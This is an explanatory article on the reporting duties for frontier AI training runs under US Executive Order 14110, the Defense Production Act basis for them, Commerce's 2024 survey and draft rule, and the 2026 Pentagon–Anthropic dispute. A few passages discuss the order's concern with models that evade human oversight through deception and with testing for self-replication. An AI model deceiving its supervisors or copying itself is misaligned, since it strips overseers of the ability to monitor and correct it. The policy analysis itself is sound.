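# Executive Order 14110's reporting requirement for frontier AI training runs, and what it would have shown about abandoned ones

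## What did the 2023 order require AI developers to report?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the federal government on the largest AI models they were training or planned to train. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final regulation to implement the requirement.

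The requirement addressed a gap in public knowledge, since a developer can train a large model and drop it without announcing either. Outsiders see the models that companies release and any test results they choose to publish, but have no regular way to learn about the rest. Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023) described the internal testing information at stake as "usually kept private". The unseen work includes abandoned runs, which a developer cancels before training begins or stops before it is complete, and shelved models, which a developer finishes training but never releases. A company may drop a model because money ran short, the results disappointed, or its testers found something that alarmed them, and outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

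### Terms and institutions

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights or parameters. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". A training run is the computing process that sets the weights. For a language model, the computer takes in trillions of small pieces of text called tokens. It repeatedly predicts the next token, measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run, duplicate or alter the model.

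Training usually has a long first stage on broad data (pre-training), followed by shorter rounds of fine-tuning that adjust the model's behavior. The order used the phrase "training run" only in a neighboring provision, about foreign customers who rent American cloud computers, and did not define it for developers' own reports. The Commerce Department's later draft regulation, in the Federal Register (2024), defines a training run as any process "by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes both stages.

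Red-team testing is a deliberate search for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, in which testers act as adversaries. They might try to get the model to give instructions for growing a pathogen or to find security holes in real software. Developers often learn more about a model's risks from these tests than from ordinary performance scores, and they can run them long before the public hears of the model.

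An executive order is a written directive through which a president sets policy for the executive branch. It can have the force of law only if the president's authority for it comes from the Constitution or Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). When President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither source supported it. For section 4.2, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 act of Congress that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

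A president also cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can generally revoke the order by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy that changed this way, a required notice telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed that in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

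Section 4.2 gave instructions to the Secretary of Commerce, so companies' duties depended on the department acting on them. The work went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which works mainly on export controls, treaty compliance and promoting American leadership in strategic technologies, according to the department's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page. BIS also surveys American industries for the Defense Department and other agencies, so it already had a way to demand information from companies.

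The requirement had a short life:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the kind the order covers.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes a proposed rule for quarterly reports and invites comments until 11 October.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order. BIS has not issued a final rule.

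### Who had to report, and about what

The reporting duty for models fell on "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use foundation models" is the order's term for large general-purpose models with dangerous abilities, defined in full below. The word "intent" extended the duty to companies that had not yet started a run. Because the phrase includes "potential", the duty applied without proof that a model was dangerous, which would have been impossible to provide before the model existed. None of the order's definitions explains how a company demonstrates an intent. A signed contract for chips seems a stronger sign than an executive's remark at a conference, but the drafters left Commerce to decide what counts.

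The order required these companies to supply "information, reports, or records" about three subjects on an ongoing basis.

The first item on the order's list covered any "ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model. A company also had to describe the physical and digital security that protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats. The order mentions integrity separately because an intruder who tampers with a run could corrupt the model without stealing anything.

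Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them. The owner and the possessor can differ, since a company may train its model on a cloud provider's machines or give a copy to a partner. The government would have needed to know both to find out where a dangerous model was.

The remaining subject was testing. Companies had to turn over the results of red-team tests on any dual-use foundation model they had developed, with a description of what they had done to meet safety objectives. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until that guidance existed, a company had to include the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on these matters:

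- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

This interim clause required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any tests. A company that had never tested its model for self-replication, for example, had no results to report on it. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, companies "must share the results of all red-team safety tests". The order's own wording is narrower. It covered "relevant" tests under NIST guidance and, in the interim, tests on the four listed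 matters.

The order separately required reports on computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines on which training takes place. Unlike the requirement for models, which applied only to companies, this one also applied to individuals and "other organizations or entities". Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they built it to rent out or left it idle. From these reports, the government would have learned who had the means to carry out a very large run, whatever the owners disclosed about their models.

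The Secretary had 90 days from the date of the order, until 28 January 2024, to impose these requirements. BIS issued its survey two days before the deadline. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce its testing guidance, so the drafters knew that reporting would start about six months before the testing standards were due, and the four interim subjects covered the period in between.

### Which models counted

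The order defined a dual-use foundation model by five features, all of which a model had to have:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, as opposed to a narrow set for one task.
- It generally uses self-supervision, a method in which the data supply their own answers. In predicting the next word of a sentence, for example, the correct answer is simply the word that follows.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters.
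- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The definition gave three examples of the last feature. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

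The weapons and cyberattack examples describe a person misusing a model. The last example, evading human control, requires no human wrongdoer, and its natural reading includes a model that deceives the people supervising it. The interim testing list supports that reading because it includes self-replication. Such a danger could arise inside a developer's own laboratory, before any customer uses the model. If misuse had been the only concern, reports at the time of release might have been enough to address much of it.

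Models met the definition even if their developers released them with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. A public chatbot's refusal to discuss pathogens did not exempt the underlying model, because the test was what that model could do, or could easily be made to do. The three examples followed the words "such as", so other serious risks could also qualify.

The definition is hard to apply before training because a developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do. The developer knows roughly how many parameters the model will have and what data will go into it, but finding out its capabilities may take months of testing even after training. Because the order required companies to report planned training, it based the requirement on the amount of computing, which a company can estimate beforehand.

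### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would make a model or computing cluster subject to the reporting requirement, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was to update these conditions regularly. Updates mattered because any fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips get faster and training methods improve. Until the Secretary defined the conditions, the order set its own thresholds, measured in operations. An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer chip, such as an addition or multiplication.

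| Subject | Interim threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
| A model using primarily biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | Machines in a single datacenter, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

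The threshold, 10^26, is a one followed by 26 zeros. On the day the order was signed, a senior official told Axios that the provision would apply to future models. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

Biological sequence data are records such as the order of units in DNA or in a protein. For models trained mainly on such data, the order set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, presumably because a fairly small specialized model could still help someone design a pathogen. This threshold is hard to reconcile with the definition, which calls for broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, because a model can pass 10^23 operations with far fewer parameters. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the European Union's AI Act give the example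 of a language model with only 600 million parameters whose training took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The interim clause applied to "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that the amount of computation alone was meant to determine whether a model had to be reported, but the order does not resolve the conflict.

The order's text alone also leaves unclear how to treat a run that was meant to exceed 10^26 operations but never did. The interim clause covered any model that "was trained" with more than the stated amount of computing, while the reporting duty extended to planned activities. Read literally, the clause would exclude a run that had not yet reached the threshold, and much of the duty to report plans would have no effect. It is more sensible to apply the threshold to a planned run's expected total, as BIS did in its proposed rule.

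The amount of computing used in training is also an imperfect measure of danger. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group measures AI models, notes that scores on standard tests still correlate with training computing, but less predictably when models differ in design, data or training method. A well-made model below the threshold may be more capable than a poorly made one above it. But the measure is useful for tracking abandoned projects, because a large enough run meets the threshold even if the model turns out badly.

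### Estimating the size of a run

The order defined integer and floating-point operations, the two kinds of arithmetic that counted, but it gave no method for adding them up. Epoch AI describes the usual shortcut. As a token passes forward through a model to produce a prediction, each parameter accounts for about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, or four operations. That makes six per parameter for every token:

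training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 500 billion parameters and a training set of 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This run is 20 percent over the threshold. It crosses 10^26 operations only after about 33 trillion tokens, five-sixths of the way through. If the developer had planned to train the same model on 30 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

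In this shortcut, each token counts twice if a developer passes the same data through the model twice. Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and Epoch AI counts only the active ones. If 50 billion of the 500 billion parameters in the example were active at a time, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, about an eighth of the threshold. An outsider therefore can't tell from a headline parameter count whether a run was reportable.

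The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice, which Epoch AI puts at around 30 to 50 percent for large distributed runs. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, would need a little under 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for models. At 40 percent of peak it would need about 29 days, and the example run of 1.2 × 10^26 would take about 35. The cluster threshold thus covered machines that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. Since the interim terms counted only machines in a single datacenter, a company could have split the same capacity between two sites and had no cluster to report, though a model trained across both would still have counted.

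Neither method is exact. The European Commission, which accepts both for the AI Act, allows an error margin of 30 percent. By that standard, a company could report 1.2 × 10^26 for a run whose true total was anywhere from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26, which could be below or above the American threshold. Outsiders' estimates are less accurate, and even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction. Only someone with the developer's own records could determine whether a run near the threshold had to be reported.

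Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's computing total includes the operations used to generate private synthetic data (training material that a model produces), even data the developer discards. It excludes model testing, and exploratory research whose only benefit is what the staff learn from it. Section 4.2 has no rules on what to count. It does not address, for example, whether a company that stops a run, changes the design and starts again should add the failed run's operations to those of the new one. Because the order set its threshold per model, the better reading is that two separately trained models have separate totals. A developer that reused the old weights in the new run would have a harder time arguing that the earlier work did not count.

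### A duty that did not depend on release

Under Section 4.2, all of these duties arose from building or holding something: "training, developing, or producing" models, "ownership and possession" of model weights, or acquiring, developing or possessing computing clusters. No duty depended on launching, selling or offering a model to customers, so deciding not to release a model did not end a company's duty to report. The section did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

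The White House fact sheet tied the reporting requirement more closely to release than the order did. It said that companies would have to notify the government "when training the model", and that the measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public". The second phrase described the purpose of the measures, but the requirement in the order's text applied equally to a company that trained a model above the threshold purely for internal use and to one preparing a product.

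The American order's reporting requirement applied to training itself, whatever the company intended to do with the model. European law instead takes the market as its reference point. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. European duties can still begin before a model is released. The European Commission expected companies that were already training or planning the largest models in August 2025 to notify it within two weeks, but only if they meant to place those models on the market.

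## Could a defense-production law be used to demand these reports?

The Defense Production Act gave the Commerce Department a solid basis for surveying AI developers once, but a weaker one for requiring quarterly reports indefinitely. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the act's power to collect information from companies, which the department had used for decades. Critics in Congress, state governments and think tanks argued that this power did not extend to commercial AI development, and no court ruled on the question.

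### The act's three working parts

The DPA dates from the Korean War, and three of its original seven parts, called titles, are still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The Defense Department places an estimated 300,000 priority orders a year, according to Rozman-Kendler (2024), then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, in testimony to a House subcommittee. Title III supports production through loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026, President Trump announced plans for up to $150 million in Title III funding for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Title VII contains the general provisions, including the power to collect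 information under section 705.

All three titles serve the "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. Mehra (2025) traces the changes in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the current definition also includes homeland security and space. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for using this expanding definition to subsidize favored industries. The broad definition helped the Biden administration, because a commercial AI model is easier to connect with homeland security or critical infrastructure than with military equipment.

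### The power to collect information

Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from "any person". The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. Willful refusal is a crime. Companies can ask for confidential treatment of what they hand over.

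The main limit is that the information the President demands must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the act. A company could dispute which part of the act an official administers by asking about a training run. In 2003, however, Congress added a sentence saying that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. An agency that relies on this sentence doesn't need to be placing an order or paying a subsidy at the time.

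Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations that limit its use. Before officials demand information, a competent authority must have defined the "scope and purpose" of the inquiry, and adequate data must not already be available from a federal or other responsible agency. The second condition was probably easy to meet for unreleased AI models, since no agency regularly collected data on them.

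President Barack Obama delegated the power to agencies in *Executive Order 13603* (2012). Section 802 gives agency heads the president's Title VII powers, with some exceptions, to carry out their duties under the act. Another provision makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for industry analyses, and the Commerce Department delegated that work to BIS. Biden's order cited the DPA without naming a section, but BIS confirmed in its proposed rule that it was using section 705.

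BIS has mostly used this power to survey particular industries. Rozman-Kendler counted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects including textiles, footwear, healthcare products, satellite imagery and semiconductors. The questions typically cover employment, finances, production, and research and development. A 2010 assessment examined counterfeit electronics after a rise in failures of military systems. It led to Senate hearings and to changes in how the government buys and tests electronic parts. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the barriers to using 3D printing in defense production, Newsroom America reported.

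### From defense suppliers to models in training

Most of the companies that section 4.2 covered were not weapons makers, so BIS had to explain what their unfinished models had to do with the defense industry. Its explanation in the Federal Register runs roughly as follows:

1. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models. Dual-use foundation models could make their products work in more environments and against more kinds of attack.
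2. Industries and governments around the world are working to build such models into their defenses, so American defense suppliers will have to do the same to stay competitive.
3. The government must therefore be ready to make sure that these suppliers can get the models, perhaps by stimulating development or supporting models of a specific type.
4. To judge whether it needs to act, the government must know how many companies are developing such models, planning to, or equipped to, and what the models under development are like.

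The last step extends the inquiry to models that nobody outside the company has seen. This is reasonable, because an official planning military supply for the next few years learns little from a list of products already on sale. The same reasoning covers a planned run that a company may later abandon, since the plan is evidence of what the industry intends to produce.

BIS gave three more reasons for wanting details. Unreliable models could cause accidents in military use, so the government needed to know how companies trained and tested them. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate models, so it needed to know about security. Adversaries might use models to develop weapons, so it needed to know which dangerous capabilities developers had found.

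The reason about adversaries fits the 2003 sentence least well. A test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen is evidence of a threat, but it reveals little about what American industry can supply. BIS tried to connect the two by saying that the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract such capabilities. The broad definition of national defense supports this argument too, but the connection is less direct than the one between a count of AI developers and the supply of AI models.

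The administration had also described the purpose differently a few months earlier. In May 2024 Rozman-Kendler, who later signed the proposed rule, told Congress that answers to the January survey would inform "safety and security standards" for frontier models and help develop guardrails that AI developers could adopt. Those aims cover the whole AI industry, including its civilian business. Anyone challenging the requirement in court could have quoted this testimony as evidence that Commerce was laying the groundwork for regulation and had added the defense rationale afterward.

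### Does the act cover only production?

The most common objection was that Congress wrote the DPA to get things made. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 21 March, contains several versions of this objection. The chairwoman, Republican Nancy Mace, cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general to the Secretary of Commerce. In her summary, they argued that the act lets the government promote production but not "gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, said that section 4.2 would encourage only the production of documents full of sensitive commercial information.

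This is wrong as a claim about the whole act, because section 705 expressly covers information. At the hearing, Chilson and another critic, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, were asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies. They said they knew of no case before the AI order, but BIS had by then been surveying companies under the act for decades. "Gatekeeping" is also a poor description of section 4.2, which required developers to report but not to wait for approval. Another witness, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, said that developers would have to submit to government-run red-team testing, but the section only required them to hand over test results.

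Chilson also argued that the United States led the world in AI, so there was no threat to its supply. That would be a strong objection to a subsidy under Title III, which exists to remedy shortfalls. It is a weaker objection to an industry study, because one purpose of a study is to find out whether a shortfall exists or is coming.

Mehra makes a more careful argument. She accepts that section 705, read alone, would give the president "significant discretion" to require reports from AI developers. But the information must help the government administer the act, and she thinks the act's purpose is to secure critical goods and services for national defense. In her view, Biden's order served other purposes, such as ethical development, transparency and the prevention of algorithmic bias, and the reports would mainly have informed future regulation.

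Her account of those ends fits the order as a whole better than it fits section 4.2. The order discussed bias and the labeling of AI-generated content, but the tests that companies had to report under section 4.2 concerned security risks such as biological weapons and self-replication. Mehra also relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision that required a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The proposed rule argued for such a connection at length, though a judge might have found parts of the argument weak.

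Mehra's own proposals weaken the claim that disclosure lies outside the act. She suggests that courts would probably defer to an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, a president can use the DPA to require some disclosures, and the dispute is over which ones are connected closely enough to defense.

Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and a final BIS rule would have been one. But the economic stakes look small. BIS estimated that the reports would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to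 report. Mehra expects higher costs because companies would hire specialists and perhaps delay products, but she gives no dollar figure. The political significance is harder to dismiss, given how many AI bills were before Congress and the state legislatures.

### Did there have to be an emergency?

Mace told the March hearing that the DPA gives the president extraordinary powers "in time of war or national emergency", and that the country was not at war. Republican representative Jay Obernolte made a similar argument to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024, saying that the act was for securing munitions in wartime and that the companies Commerce wanted to hear from had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that modern defense depends on AI, semiconductors, data centers and drones. The exchange appears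 in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a post by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that sided with Obernolte.

The statute gives this objection little support. Section 705 does not mention war or emergency, and it covers "any person", not just defense contractors. Obama's order directs agencies to assess industry's capabilities "in peacetime and times of national emergency". Earlier surveys had covered footwear and healthcare products, which are no more closely related to munitions than AI is.

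Critics can find more support in an objection President George H. W. Bush made when Congress renewed the act in 1992. He said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark was not binding, and Congress added the sentence on industry studies 11 years later, which suggests that legislators did not share his view.

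Some Republican complaints were about policy more than law. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found it inconsistent that Biden had used the DPA for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Her objection doesn't affect whether section 705 covers AI companies, though it may be a fair criticism of the president's priorities.

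The order's defenders pointed to Congress's inaction, which is a weak argument because inaction does not expand the powers that an existing statute gives the president. Democratic representative Gerald Connolly said that the president was obliged to act because Congress had not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told the hearing that Biden had turned to the DPA in the absence of legislation. That absence may explain why he used an old statute, but the case for section 4.2 has to rest on what Congress had already enacted.

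### Reports with no end date

The strongest objection concerns how long the reporting would last. BIS's earlier industry surveys had each covered one industry at one point in time. Section 4.2 called for information "on an ongoing basis", and the proposed rule would have required quarterly reports. Mace complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was not going away.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, gives the most balanced assessment. It calls the main public objections, about production and the lack of an emergency, "legally dubious". But it also describes the order's peacetime use of section 705 as aggressive and unusual by historical standards, and says this use raises potentially troubling issues of executive overreach. The indefinite reporting was also unusual. BIS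 had assessed the American AI sector in 1994, but that was a conventional assessment.

Section 705 sets no limit on how often the government can ask for information. It covers "reports", in the plural, and lets the president make companies keep records, a duty that normally lasts for some time. Obama's order told agencies to assess the industrial base "on an ongoing basis", the same phrase that Biden's order used. Commerce also already collected annual reports under Title VII, in which American defense exporters must disclose their offset agreements, the side benefits that foreign governments demand when they buy weapons. Those reports show that regular reporting is compatible with the act, but opponents of the AI requirement could point out that Congress provided for them in a separate provision, section 723, and never wrote one for AI.

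The requirement to define an inquiry's scope in advance may have been a bigger problem for the proposed rule than its quarterly schedule. Under the draft, BIS would have sent each company questions that "must address, but may not be limited to" the listed topics, which included any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. A company could have argued that an inquiry with no end date and no closed list of subjects had no defined scope. BIS could probably have fixed this in the final rule by narrowing the list, and still required quarterly reports.

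Nobody had sued over the requirement when LawAI wrote its memo, and no suit appears to have followed before Trump revoked the order. Critics had little to challenge apart from the January 2024 survey, because the quarterly rule was still a draft. The companies that received the survey were best placed to sue, but that would have meant a public dispute with the agency that also controls their export licenses. The fact that they didn't sue is therefore weak evidence that they thought the demand was lawful.

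### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The use of the DPA for AI came up again in February 2026, in a dispute over a much stronger power than demanding reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic's contract barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

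Biden had used section 705, which is in Title VII, to make companies tell the government about their models. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, under which the government can demand the product itself. A company that answers a section 705 demand still decides what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work, and can allocate its services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. Officials routinely use the power to prioritize contracts, but they have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and its limits are largely untested.

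Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first was for Claude as it stood, without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of what it sold. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation wording arguably favors the government. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety restrictions. That looks much more like ordering a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize, and it could also raise free speech questions.

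Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, since the government had already applied it. But the order used only the DPA's power to collect information, and no court had reviewed it, so it offered little support for compelling a company to supply or alter a model. Chilson had warned in March 2024 that the order contained no limiting principle and that later officials would go further. Hegseth's threat partly confirms that warning, although Title I's powers to compel long predate Biden's order. Rozenshtein also notes the irony that Republicans had condemned the far milder reporting requirement as overreach.

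Section 705 could be enough to make a developer disclose a model it has decided not to release, but it gives the government no right to use the model. To obtain it, officials would have to use Title I, whose regulations normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". A shelved model seems to qualify, since its developer has never supplied it to anyone, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

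## How did the Commerce Department carry the order out in 2024?

The Commerce Department questioned AI developers once under section 4.2, through the January 2024 survey, and then proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. The proposed rule describes the quarterly system in detail, but BIS never put it into force. Much less is public about the survey.

### The January 2024 survey

On 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event that the department was using the DPA to make companies tell it "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data for review. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI quotes her in its tracker of the order's implementation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact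 sheet published three days later, described a narrower requirement, under which developers of "the most powerful AI systems" had to report safety test results and other vital information, along with any large computing clusters.

The fact sheet is closer to the order. Training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Most people would call that a large language model, but its training takes only about a sixteenth of the computation needed to reach the threshold in section 4.2. Raimondo's description was also too narrow in one respect, since the threshold applied to any AI model, not just language models.

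A single survey could not deliver the "every time" she had promised. If a company decided in March 2024 to train a new model, BIS would not necessarily have learned of the decision from a January questionnaire. To learn of such decisions, BIS needed either a series of surveys or a standing rule.

BIS did not explain in the Federal Register how it identified the companies to survey. A developer that kept its plans quiet might never have received the questions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini refers only to "select companies" in its note on the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. In mid-2024 Stanford HAI still rated the requirement as in progress, partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. Even specialists had trouble following what Commerce was doing. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, inferred only in September that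 the White House's January statement had probably referred to this survey (*US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced*, 2024).

The evidence about what the department asked companies is indirect. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note from the day of Raimondo's remarks, lists computing power, ownership of the data fed to a model, and the details of safety testing. The item on data ownership is doubtful, because the order covered ownership of the model weights and did not mention ownership of data.

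A better source is the October 2024 comment on the proposed rule from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members. SIIA (2024) asked BIS to refine its questionnaire, and the requests indicate what the January version contained. The requests concern the benchmarks BIS collected to assess a model's general performance, its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities, and the role of outside evaluators in a company's decisions. SIIA also thought it would often be more appropriate to ask whether a company had the right safety measures in place than to focus on a "pause" in development or deployment, and it asked for more room to explain answers.

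The reference to a pause suggests that BIS asked developers under what circumstances they would stop work on a model. That is close to asking about abandoned runs, but a company could describe its policy on pausing without disclosing a run it had stopped. SIIA did not quote the questions, so its comment doesn't show whether BIS asked about pausing policies or about runs that had been stopped.

In 2025 BIS asked the White House budget office, which approves federal questionnaires, to renew its general permission to run industry surveys. The supporting statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the agency's recent work. This is probably the January survey, although the statement gives no date. BIS normally sends companies a spreadsheet made up mostly of menus and check boxes, with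 few open-ended questions. The January survey may have taken the same form, which would explain SIIA's request. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and one year of estimates.

BIS typically completes a final report 12 to 18 months after another agency requests an assessment, and offers respondents a public version with combined figures. If that period is counted from the day BIS issued the survey, a report on frontier AI would have been due between January and July 2025, about when the order was revoked, which removed the reason for writing it. The 2025 filing mentions no findings. The proposed rule directs readers to a federal website for the background materials of earlier surveys under the same permission, so the questionnaire may be there. Neither document gives the number of companies that answered or the number of models and planned runs they reported.

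### From a survey to a standing duty

Under BIS's existing regulations, nobody had to respond until the agency issued a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) points out. The proposed rule would have required developers to report without being asked, including any that BIS had failed to identify. BIS announced the rule on 9 September 2024 in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which described the January exercise as a "pilot survey". The draft appeared in the Federal Register two days later and would have added section 702.7 to the industry survey regulations in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

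A "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify BIS on engaging in an applicable activity, or planning to do so within six months. The draft defined two such activities:

- conducting a training run of any AI model that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

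Covered U.S. persons included American citizens, lawful permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organized under American law, along with their foreign branches. The draft also covered nonprofit organizations, universities and research centers. The definition depended on who conducted the run, regardless of where the computers were. A California company training a model in a Norwegian data center would have had to report it. But a subsidiary incorporated in Norway is normally a separate entity, so a run it conducted itself would apparently have fallen outside the rule.

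The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training, which makes the threshold harder to apply. The order set its threshold for a model, while the draft set one for a run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 in fine-tuning. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but if each stage is a separate run, neither is reportable. BIS presumably meant to add the stages together, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting up its training, but the text leaves this unclear.

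The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group for technology companies, called the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies would not have to report. CCIA and SIIA also wanted a common method for measuring a model's training computation, and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The draft's only counting instruction was to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the convention also used in the six-operation shortcut.

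BIS's draft also changed the order's cluster definition. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters, and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single datacenter. A company that split its machines between two sites might therefore still have had to report them if fast enough links connected the sites. The draft also excluded "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in a calculation, from the theoretical maximum speed. Chipmakers often quote higher speeds that assume sparsity.

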